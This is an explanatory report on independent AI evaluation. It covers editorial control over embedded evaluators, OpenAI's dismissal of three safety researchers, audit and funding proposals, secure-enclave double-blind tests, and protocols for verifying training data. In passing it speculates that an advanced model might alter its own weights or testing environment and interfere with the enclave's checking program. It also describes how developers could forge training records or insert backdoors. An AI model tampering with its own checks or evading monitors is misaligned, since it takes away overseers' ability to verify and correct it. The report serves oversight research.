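In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence". Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Accenture's evaluators will have access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. When Anthropic announced its choice, it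 was still working out what the evaluators could see and how they would report it.

In the negotiations that followed, the companies offered less generous terms than they had pledged. Reuters reported in October, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought strict editorial control as recently as 5 October because they feared that published findings would expose trade secrets. One person said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed by 8 October.

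Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while the two sides got to know each other. This exception could matter a great deal for Faculty if Anthropic counts it as new.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. These terms are much the same as those in the Hugging Face inquiry.

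Both companies could formally keep their September promises and still prevent an important finding from reaching the public. A developer could leave the conclusions to the evaluator but remove the supporting evidence as confidential. Reuters saw an existing contract that allows this because it bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Another person with experience of such dealings told Reuters that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

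Evaluators have tried to set their own terms. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The White House accord does not specify how outside evaluators should work.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Embedded evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to say. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Part of the alleged misconduct involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. The three were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, and two had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

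Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. He added that it gave no details and put nothing in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

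Balesni gave a similar account in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He wrote that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations and implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. The researchers wrote in their joint letter that he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

OpenAI said its dismissals of three safety researchers "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that the three had broken clear policies, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

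The public evidence does not show which account is right. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that press reports did not identify the information or the organisation that received it. It also notes that the *Journal* did not link the dismissals to the METR inquiry. OpenAI may have legal reasons not to give details. If employees shared secrets without permission, the company would have good reason to act, because leaks from one inspection will make it less willing to accept another.

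Employees who remain at OpenAI have to guess how they may work with outside safety organisations. In their letter, the three asked the company to set this out clearly, to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would protect honest employees and help the company discipline anyone who broke them, so it has little reason to delay. Without such rules, an evaluator may have every access right in the contract and still find no employee willing to explain the data.

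### Proposed standards

Several evaluation groups have voluntarily adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions that includes disclosure questions about the circumstances of an evaluation and any conflicts of interest. NPR describes one such disclosure by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release, but SecureBio received four and reduced the scope of its tests. AEF-1, which states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, made the shortfall public but could not prevent it.

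Brundage and colleagues propose more ambitious audits that would examine a company as a whole, including its security, decision-making and the models it uses only internally. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information and rely less on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues recommend this level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

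At the fourth level, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues concede that neither this level nor the third is feasible yet. The Hugging Face inquiry does not fit neatly into the scheme, because its investigators read unusually sensitive records but answered a much narrower set of questions than a full audit would cover.

A few members of the audit team could sign a stricter confidentiality agreement than their colleagues and read the most sensitive material on site. Companies could correct factual errors in the draft report but not influence its conclusions. The public might receive a redacted report, while the company's board and sometimes a regulator would receive the full one. This last step would do most to resolve the dispute over publication, because an official who had read both versions could tell whether the company had removed a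 trade secret or an embarrassing result.

Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. A conclusion about how a company stores its weights may stay valid for months, but one about a model's behaviour can be outdated within days of an update.

Some of the people behind *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from greater demand for audits. This doesn't make the paper's proposals wrong, but it is a good reason to take seriously its recommendation for a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

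### Who chooses and pays the examiner

A developer that can pick its examiner has a reason to pick a lenient one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that AI companies have all the bargaining power and can almost dictate terms. The same article reports that Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to encourage companies to adopt Anthropic's AI tools. The two firms' press releases about the evaluation did not address this possible conflict of interest.

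Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, recall the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen overlooked signs of fraud, and Enron collapsed. Accenture has a similar mix of roles, though nobody has shown that it would do the same. *Frontier AI Auditing* would require auditors to disclose financial ties, and standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor.

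An evaluator can refuse payment and still not be fully independent. METR took no fee for the Hugging Face inquiry, but it accepted computing credits it valued at about $400,000. It has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. An evaluator that loses access may be unable to do its work.

Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the leading developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. In 2025, 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending would have come to roughly $10 million to $50 million. Even the lower amount would cover the computing for about 25 inquiries on the scale of METR's. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period so that none depended on a single client.

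Paying examiners from a fund would end the developer's control over their fees and probably over the choice of examiner. The developer could still deny them access, limit their time or withhold their findings. Preventing that would require either a legal right of access, like the European Commission's, or customers, insurers or investors who insist on an audit.

### Secrets and the supply of evaluators

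Developers reasonably fear that an evaluator will take their training methods to a competitor. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion include having employees watch embedded teams work and barring embedded evaluators from working at another company at the same time. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms.

These measures make the inspection less effective. An observer from the company learns what the evaluators suspect and may see their test questions. Employees may also be less candid with a colleague in the room. Evaluators who can work at only one company cannot easily compare its safeguards with those of its competitors. Restricting observers to the rooms where evaluators handle the most sensitive files would protect most secrets and keep interviews private.

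The restrictions also reduce the number of evaluators available. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 people are qualified for this work and that six developers each want a team of five for a year. If every evaluator must then wait a year before moving to another company, 30 will be working and 30 will be waiting, with none left to investigate a sudden incident or advise a government. A shortage would also strengthen the developers' case for choosing large consulting firms with many other interests in the industry.

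Goyal and colleagues contrast a small group of embedded evaluators who have extensive access with a larger group of outside auditors who have less access but more independence. Regulators could use both, with outside auditors looking for faults in models the public can already use and embedded teams concentrating on the internal models, stored weights and training records that outsiders cannot access.

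Brundage and colleagues recommend accreditation and legal protection for good-faith auditors, which might attract more people to the work. They also suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for auditors to read. METR's trouble with its AI helpers suggests that, at least for now, people would still have to check such summaries against the originals, and would therefore see the sensitive material themselves.

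## Testing a secret model in a secure enclave

Every embedded evaluator who reads a developer's secrets is one more person who could leak them. The developer can appoint someone to watch the evaluators, but the watcher then learns the secrets too. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) calls this the recursive oversight problem and argues that an auditor could avoid it by using software to test information without reading it.

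This problem arises from two simpler ones. As in Arrow's disclosure paradox, an owner who shares a secret loses control of it. The owner also often has to reveal other information to prove a single fact. A driving licence proves that its holder is old enough to enter a bar, but it also shows everything else on the card, and nobody would accept a birth date cut out of it. Similarly, a developer can't prove a test score without showing somebody the model and the test.

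### Structured transparency

Trask and colleagues use the term structured transparency for arrangements that enforce a rule about who may learn what, when, and what they may do with it. For example, a bomb-sniffing dog shows whether a bag contains explosives and reveals nothing else about the contents. A secret ballot tells the public how many votes each side received without revealing how anyone voted.

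The framework has five requirements, which Trask and colleagues explain with the example of a letter. The last column of the table applies them to a test of a secret model.

| Requirement | In a letter | In a test of a secret model |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope stops the postal service from reading the letter | The evaluator cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot read the questions |
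| Output privacy | The writer leaves out anything the recipient should not learn | Nobody can work out the weights or the questions from the score |
| Input verification | The signature shows who wrote the letter | The score belongs to the named model and the agreed questions |
| Output verification | The wax seal shows that nobody tampered with the letter | The agreed test ran in full, and nobody changed the result |
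| Flow governance | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | Neither side alone can change the rules or use the secrets for something else |

Privacy and verification often conflict, because an evaluator who cannot see a model will struggle to check that it is the right one. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applies the five requirements to AI, warns that an arrangement that only protects privacy may leave recipients unable to trust what they receive.

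A test can meet all five requirements and still not be worthwhile. Trask and colleagues stress that the tools enforce whatever rules their designers choose, so a developer and a lenient evaluator could run a perfectly secure test with questions that no model would fail.

Cryptographers have several ways to compute with data without revealing it. Homomorphic encryption keeps the data encrypted during the calculation, but it needs a lot of computing power even for simple tasks. Secure multi-party computation divides the work among several parties so that none sees the others' data, but they must exchange a great many messages. A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond the truth of a statement, to show that a particular model produced an answer. Gloria Z (2026) notes in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that this slows the model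 by several orders of magnitude.

Secure enclaves, also called trusted execution environments or TEEs, are much faster because the data is encrypted only outside the processor and the calculation runs normally. But users have to trust the hardware.

### How an enclave protects data

Someone who rents an ordinary machine from a cloud company has to trust the company not to read their data while the machine processes it, or to run a different program and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. The cloud company could still cheat, but only with the help of the chip's manufacturer.

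The protection starts with secret numbers, unique to each chip, that the manufacturer burns into the hardware. The chip uses them to derive a private key for signing messages, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the public keys, so an outsider can confirm that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip creates another key each time an enclave starts and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An administrator who inspected the memory or the disk would find only scrambled data, because the keys stay in parts of the hardware that no software can read. When the enclave stops, the chip destroys the memory key.

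Encryption doesn't protect data if the program inside the enclave sends it to someone else. The operating system in an enclave therefore has no keyboard, screen or remote login, and its programs can send only limited messages to the outside. Users need a way to check that the enclave is running this restricted software.

The chip gives them one by measuring the software as it loads. A measurement is a hash, a short code computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. Each layer of software measures the next before handing over control, from the firmware that starts the machine up to the program that runs the test.

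The chip then signs the hashes with its private key to produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software it has loaded. A user who requests an attestation supplies a random number, which the chip includes so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation also contains a fresh public key from the enclave, which the user uses to encrypt data so that only the enclave can read it.

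A hash alone shows that the software has not changed, but not what it does. Outsiders can learn what it does if the developers publish the source code and make the build reproducible, so that anyone who compiles the code gets exactly the same file. A user can then compile the code, hash the resulting file and compare that hash with the one in the attestation. Users who lack the time can rely on someone else's comparison, and one honest person who gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

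Only the manufacturer can rebuild the lowest layers, the processor's own firmware and microcode, so users have to trust Intel or AMD for these. Trask and colleagues think users get some protection because every customer receives the same firmware, which makes it hard to target just one. The attestation also reports the firmware version, so a user can refuse to send data to a machine whose version has known faults.

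### Two parties that distrust each other

Cloud companies sell enclaves to protect a customer from the owner of the machine. In a test of a secret model, two customers share the enclave and also need protection from each other.

Computer scientists illustrate the task with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could write a short program that takes both balances, outputs who has more and deletes everything. Each millionaire reads the program, uses attestation to check that the enclave is running it, and then sends a balance.

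The millionaires' program contains no secrets, so both millionaires can read all of it. But a developer's code for running a model may contain valuable methods, and an evaluator's code may reveal how the test works. In that case, each side would have to approve code it cannot fully see.

*Double Blind Evals* proposes that each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. A checking program inside the enclave confirms that the blacked-out parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers. None of the approved operations can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator therefore learns that the hidden code cannot leak the questions, without seeing how the developer combined the operations.

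The same check cannot show whether the hidden code weakens the model's answers, because a developer could do this using only approved operations. To rule this out, the evaluator would need to read more of the code or compare the results with those of the public version.

A full test begins when the two sides agree to work together and one of them, the host, starts and pays for the enclave. The host can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. Both sides then request an attestation. If they need to fit their code together, each can upload a fake version of its model or test, in the same format as the real one, for the other side to practise on.

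Next, both sides upload their real code, the weights and the test questions through encrypted connections. Each side reviews the other's code, and the enclave runs the test only after both have approved. It then sends the result to the recipients the two sides chose earlier and shuts down.

Because the developer has to approve the test before anyone knows the score, it cannot veto an embarrassing result. If the developer hosted the enclave, it could switch it off, but it would have to do so without knowing the score, and the evaluator would notice. An evaluator or a neutral company would still be a better host.

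As long as the approved code passes the evaluator's questions on unchanged, the developer also cannot secretly swap them for easier ones, as Goyal and colleagues did in their simulation of falsified answers. In an ordinary test through an API, the evaluator cannot directly check whether the model received the original questions.

An enclave would also help a regulator that wants to keep its questions secret. The European Commission can already order a provider to switch off logging during an evaluation, but it has to trust the provider to obey. If the evaluation ran inside an enclave, the provider could not read the questions even if it kept logging.

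### The 2024 pilot

In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues describe what they believe was the first trial of this kind between two organisations on Nvidia's H100, the first graphics chip with an enclave mode. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran the trial in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. OpenMined's program PySyft managed the uploads and approvals.

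The trial used no real secrets. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows from a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio replaced AISI's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, so neither party owned the machine. Microsoft and Nvidia provided the services that checked the attestations.

Drafting, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, about 4 percent of the total, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what the computer should do.

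The test had only five questions, so it shows little about how long a serious evaluation would take. The time spent reaching agreement is more informative. Participants complained that the process exposed them to too much technical detail, and they wanted something as simple as the padlock web browsers show for a secure connection. Two years later, *Double Blind Evals* still described legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

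The pilot also let the researcher who proposed the test see the model's architecture (the plan of its layers and connections). This did not matter for GPT-2, but a company would want to hide the architecture of an unreleased model.

### The Gemini evaluation

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first such test with real secrets. *Double Blind Evals* is the technical report on it. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps private. OpenMined again supplied the software.

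For the first test, MLCommons, a consortium that produces tests for AI systems, supplied prompts that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve set of its AILuminate benchmark. They covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that works on AI auditing, ran the test and judged the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second test with its own secret prompts, meant to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

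Evaluators have good reason to keep such questions secret. *Double Blind Evals* cites a study by Xu and colleagues, which found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models examined. Google had previously protected outside evaluators' prompts through contracts and promises not to log them, which work only if the company keeps its word and nobody makes a mistake.

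The enclave ran on a virtual machine in Google's cloud, with an Intel processor that encrypts its memory and a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Google sent the weights into the enclave when the enclave started. AVERI encrypted its prompts before sending them in and decrypted the answers.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that the evaluator could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google could not see the answers either.

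The paper admits three weaknesses in the protection of the prompts:

- Google could not run the model using only open-source components, so nobody outside the company could inspect all the code or check all of it against the approved list.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders cannot reproduce the finished version exactly, because the build process uses private signing keys.
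- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted it. The paper lists all three as matters for future work.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud, wrote code that the evaluators could not inspect and operated the service that verified the enclave. The weights never left Google's infrastructure, which is strong evidence that they stayed secret. The evidence that the prompts stayed secret from Google is weaker because it depends partly on trusting Google. Nothing suggests that the company abused this trust. The prompts would still have been harder to leak than in an ordinary API test, where they arrive on the developer's servers in readable form.

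*Double Blind Evals* publishes no scores or running time, so readers learn that the two sides completed the tests, but not how safe the model was or whether it did worse on secret questions than on public ones. People from all the participating organisations wrote the paper, and Google was an early funder of OpenMined, so an independent check of the set-up would be valuable.

The evaluators had black-box access, meaning they sent prompts and read answers. An enclave could in principle offer more, because the evaluator's code runs in the same enclave as the weights. The code could examine the model's activations, or fine-tune the model until it stopped refusing requests and then delete the altered copy. The two sides would have to limit the results released from such tests more strictly, since activations can reveal parts of the model.

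### What a test in an enclave costs

Both OpenMined papers state that the enclave mode of Nvidia's chips slows computing by less than 5 percent, a figure they take from Nvidia and did not measure. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) did measure overhead, but on an enclave without a graphics chip.

They ran Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on Amazon's Nitro enclaves. To fit it into the available memory, they compressed the weights to 4 bits each, a step called quantisation. They then compared the enclave with ordinary machines, using 500 prompts from each of three tests, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation.

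| Set-up | Cost of 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Correct answers on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 processor cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 processor cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics chip, 16-bit weights | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

With the same number of cores, the enclave was only about 10 percent slower than an ordinary machine. It cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because Amazon's system required a larger machine and the test could use only half of its cores.

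Doing without a graphics chip was much more expensive. Schnabl and colleagues report that it cost 21.7 times as much, but that figure is for an ordinary processor outside an enclave. By the prices in the table, the enclave cost about 48 times as much as the graphics chip.

At these speeds, an audit of 100,000 tokens would take about 15 hours in the enclave and just over 8 minutes on the graphics chip. Few regulators would object to paying $5.80, and they could wait until the next day for answers to a short list of questions. But some of the agent transcripts that METR read at OpenAI ran to millions of tokens. A million tokens would take more than six days in this enclave, which makes it too slow for long tests of autonomous behaviour.

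Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves with graphics chips could bring the overhead down to about five times the normal cost, far higher than Nvidia's figure of 5 percent. Neither figure comes from a test of a leading model, so a regulator planning such a test should first measure the overhead on the actual system.

*Attestable Audits* also addresses whether customers get the model that the evaluator tested, which the Gemini evaluation left open. The enclave hashes the weights and the test, signs a statement that binds both hashes to the score, and publishes the statement in a public register. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the hash of the weights and runs the model only if it matches. The customer receives a signed statement with each answer.

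A developer therefore could not pass the audit with a harmless model and then sell a dangerous one through the same service. The check does not cover copies of the model that run outside an enclave or show how the developer trained the weights.

### How much a small result can reveal

Suppose a test covers twelve kinds of hazard and the enclave releases one number for each, the percentage of answers that broke the rules, rounded to a whole number. Each percentage has 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so it carries log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits of information. The twelve together carry about 80 bits.

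A model with a trillion 8-bit weights holds 8 trillion bits. Even if a thief could use every bit of the result to smuggle out part of the model, the enclave would have to release 100 billion such reports to leak all of it. Grades would carry even less information. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* rates each hazard on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent, so twelve such grades carry only about 28 bits.

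This limit protects the weights very well as long as nothing but the report leaves the enclave, but it does not protect individual facts, because even a very short message can be sensitive. One percentage could show that an unreleased model answers most questions about nerve agents, and a thief who saw it would learn that the model is worth stealing. A one-bit answer, yes or no, could confirm that a developer had trained its model on a particular stolen document.

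Someone who compares several reports may also learn more than any single report was meant to reveal. Suppose a model gives forbidden answers to 36 of 200 questions, and to 37 of 201 after the evaluator adds another question. If its other answers stayed the same, anyone who sees both counts knows that it gave a forbidden answer to the new question.

Rounding hides the answer here because both results round to 18 percent. It would not hide the answer in a test of ten questions with three violations, because adding an eleventh question would change the rate from 30 percent to 36 percent if the answer was a violation and 27 percent if it wasn't.

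The two sides can reduce this risk by fixing the questions and the number of runs in advance, and by requiring a minimum number of questions behind each percentage. They can also use differential privacy, which adds controlled random error to the results. Trask and colleagues explain that this strictly limits how likely anyone is to work out a single item from the published figures. The error also makes the test less precise, which could be a problem for a regulator if a model scored close to a danger threshold.

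In the Gemini evaluation, the model's answers left the enclave, not just percentages, because AVERI's staff judged the answers themselves. If a test produced 1,000 answers of about 3,000 characters each, they would come to about 24 million bits, or 300,000 times as much as the twelve percentages. That is still a tiny fraction of the size of a model with a trillion weights. The answers would also be of little use to someone trying to copy the model, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass on reasoning ability to its smaller models. The greater danger is that one of the answers contains usable instructions for a weapon.

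MLCommons normally uses specialised AI models to identify answers that break its rules. Evaluators could run these models inside the enclave and release only the percentages of rule-breaking answers. They would have to trust the models' classifications, and nobody would notice a worrying answer that was misclassified. For a first test of a new model, it is probably better to let a few people read the answers under a confidentiality agreement.

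### The chip maker's keys

An attestation is only as reliable as the keys it depends on. AMD, Intel and Nvidia create the keys in their chips and issue the certificates that authenticate them. Anyone who obtained the certifying keys could certify a machine that had no protection. Gloria Z, who wrote her analysis during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, considers trust in these keys the hardest assumption to accept.

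A European regulator testing an American model might reasonably decide that Intel would not risk its business to help an AI company cheat. A rival state would be less confident, because all three manufacturers are American and their government could pressure them.

Gloria Z's main reply is to make chips easier to audit. Projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra publish designs for security chips, some of which are already used in commercial products, including Chromebooks. Outsiders can check an open design for faults and hidden functions, but they still have to trust the factory to follow the design and the company to protect the keys. A physically unclonable function could help with the keys by deriving a chip's identity from tiny irregularities in its material, so the manufacturer would not have to supply one.

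The two sides could also run the test on chips from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each manufacturer's chips independently have a 5 percent chance of being compromised. If users accept a result only when enclaves from three manufacturers agree, the chance that all three are compromised is about 1 in 8,000. But the weights and questions are now in three places, and the chance that at least one of them is compromised rises to about 14 percent.

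Using enclaves from several manufacturers is therefore useful when a false result would be worse than a leak. But a developer with a very valuable model would probably insist on a single enclave it trusted.

### Custody of the machine

Enclave designers originally worried about hostile software, such as a program run by a dishonest administrator with full control of the operating system. Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to interfere. Locked cages and cameras deter intruders in an ordinary data centre, but they do not help if the evaluator distrusts the building's owner.

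An enclave can also leak information even when its encryption works perfectly. An observer may learn something from how long a calculation takes, how the program uses memory or how much data travels in and out. Researchers have documented many weaknesses of both kinds in commercial enclaves. Manufacturers can often correct them with an update, but removing some of the features responsible would slow the chips.

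Gloria Z considers these problems numerous but fixable, and expects years of testing by security researchers to reduce them. Open designs would help the researchers. Until then, the two sides can choose a host that neither controls, as in the 2024 pilot, or guard the machine together. This protection again depends on people, but a guard can watch a locked room without knowing any of the secrets inside it.

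### Software that the measurement misses

A user can check only the software the chip has measured. Programs often change their behaviour according to settings stored elsewhere. If the measurement leaves out those settings, two enclaves with the same hash may behave differently. The security firm Trail of Bits emphasised this problem when it audited WhatsApp's enclave system for private AI features.

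The measurement also records only what the chip loaded at the start, and the software may change later. *Double Blind Evals* speculates that if an advanced model tried to alter its own weights or testing environment, the hashes would stop matching and the machine would halt immediately. To detect such a change, the enclave would have to keep checking itself after launch, and the model might interfere with the checking program.

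Reproducible builds help because they let outsiders find out exactly what the measured software does. Engineers can also remove everything the test does not need and include the settings in the measurement. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI services, starts its enclaves with a small program that enforces a measured list of settings and adds its findings to the attestation.

All of this is ordinary engineering, but companies have to keep doing it. Gloria Z says that a busy company may neglect an update or fail to withdraw an old key, and that an attacker would probably look for such lapses first. She also sees a commercial reason for companies to do better, since Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use enclaves to assure customers that nobody reads their conversations with AI. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) announced further products of this kind for Google Cloud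 in June 2026. But these customers mainly need protection from a dishonest administrator, so companies gain little by making a product strong enough to withstand a foreign government.

### Models too large for one machine

In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues reported that enclaves could not yet span several graphics chips. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite fitted on one H100 chip, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so a developer would need at least 13 H100s to store it, and more to run it.

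*Double Blind Evals* names clusters of protected chips with encrypted connections as its next goal. Each chip would have to prove its identity and software to the others before the developer released the weights. However, the report on the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between chips might reveal proprietary details of the model even if nobody could read the messages, and called for research on this before anyone relied on large clusters.

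Until clusters are ready, developers could submit a smaller version of a model. *Attestable Audits* provides for compressing the model inside an enclave, which signs a statement so that the evaluator can be sure the small version came from the large one.

But compression also makes a model less capable. The compressed Llama answered 51.4 percent of the knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on a graphics chip. Part of that gap came from a difference in how much text the two could process at once. If a regulator had set a danger threshold of 55 percent on a similar test, the compressed model would have passed as safe while the version customers used exceeded the limit.

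## Checking claims about training data and code without seeing them

A test in an enclave can show how a model answers questions, but not how its developer trained it. Very different training runs can produce models that give the same answers, such as a refusal to discuss pathogens.

Training data helps an examiner decide what to test first. If it includes a lot of text on breaking into software, for instance, the examiner can start with tests of hacking. But a developer could hand over a false dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes ways to detect this without repeating the whole training run. If a government repeated every run, it would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

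### How the developer commits to a record

In this protocol, the developer gives the examiner a training transcript, which contains the training data, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A segment is the stretch of training between two checkpoints.

Transcripts are easy to fake if the developer controls where training starts. The developer could claim that the finished model's weights were its random starting weights. It could also write artificial training examples, or reorder real ones, to push the weights in a chosen direction. The 2024 paper *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* notes that a successful forgery would make a model appear both to have trained on a document and not to have trained on it.

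Choi and colleagues prevent this by deriving the starting weights and the order of the training data from the dataset. The developer computes a hash of every item, combines the hashes with a number of its choice, and hashes the result to get a seed. A public random-number generator then uses the seed to set the weights and the order. Changing a single character in one document changes both completely.

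The hash is a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the dataset without revealing it. A developer that later swaps in a cleaner dataset would also need checkpoints that fit a new starting point and data order. Choi and colleagues argue, informally, that no efficient method could find such checkpoints. If the developer arranges the hashes in a tree with a single hash at the top, it can show the examiner one document and prove that the document belongs to the dataset without showing the rest.

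### Retraining and the memory test

To check a segment, the examiner loads the checkpoint from its start, trains on the data listed for it and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The two will not match exactly because hardware introduces small random differences, so the examiner calculates the error as the gap between them divided by the distance the weights moved during the segment. If the weights moved 10 units and the retrained version ends 0.2 units from the reported checkpoint, the error is 2 percent. Retraining an accurately reported segment several times shows how much error to tolerate.

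Retraining every segment would cost as much as the original run, so the protocol also includes a cheaper test. A language model is unusually good at predicting text it has just read, and this advantage fades as training continues. For a document d and a checkpoint W, the test measures

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d,

where loss is a measure of how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest run, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model reads d. If the listed documents show no such jump, the model probably did not train on them in that segment.

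The examiner needs only about 1 percent of the documents. The test takes four sets of loss measurements, each on a sample of that size, and measuring loss takes about a third as much compute as training on the same text. The test therefore uses 4 × 1% × 1/3, or about 1.3 percent of the compute used in the original run, not counting any retraining.

Choi and colleagues tried the tests on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. They saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, which divided the training run into 18 segments. They then simulated four kinds of cheating.

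| Deception | What exposed it |
|---|---|
| Joining the start of one run to the end of another | A sudden jump in the weights, and no memory of data from before the join |
| Inventing checkpoints between two real ones | No jump in memory at the invented checkpoints |
| Adding undeclared data to one segment | An unusually large change in the weights, confirmed by retraining |
| Leaving out 5, 50 or 95 percent of a segment's data | Too many documents that the model did not remember |

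The memory test could not detect added data, because the examiner did not know which documents to test. Retraining did detect it, even when the addition was only 5 percent computer code. The memory effect also appeared in Pythia, a family of public models, and was clearer in the 1-billion-parameter version than in smaller ones. This trend is encouraging, but leading models are hundreds of times larger than any of these.

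### How many segments to check

If 1 percent of a training run's 10,000 segments are false, an examiner who retrains 300 randomly chosen segments has about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one false segment. This takes 3 percent of the compute used in the original run.

These checks work badly against a developer that cheats in only a few places. If two of the 10,000 segments are false, 300 random checks have about a 6 percent chance of finding at least one. To raise that to 95 percent, the examiner would have to retrain about 78 percent of the run.

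The developer may need only a few segments. If the whole run used 10 trillion tokens, each segment would contain 1 billion. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 300 million tokens of training on dangerous biology, which would fill less than a third of one segment. Adding that much to a single segment would probably cause a visible jump in the weights, but the developer could spread it over ten segments, at 3 percent of each. Random checks would then pick at least one of the ten only about 26 percent of the time.

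Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments. An examiner can improve the odds of catching it by choosing segments where the weights changed by an unusual amount, or where cheating would be most useful. Fine-tuning after the main run is usually short, so an examiner might be able to retrain all of it.

The protocol has other gaps. A developer could make small changes to the weights to insert a backdoor, or report a false learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) to disguise the effect of added data. The memory test also seems to weaken towards the end of training.

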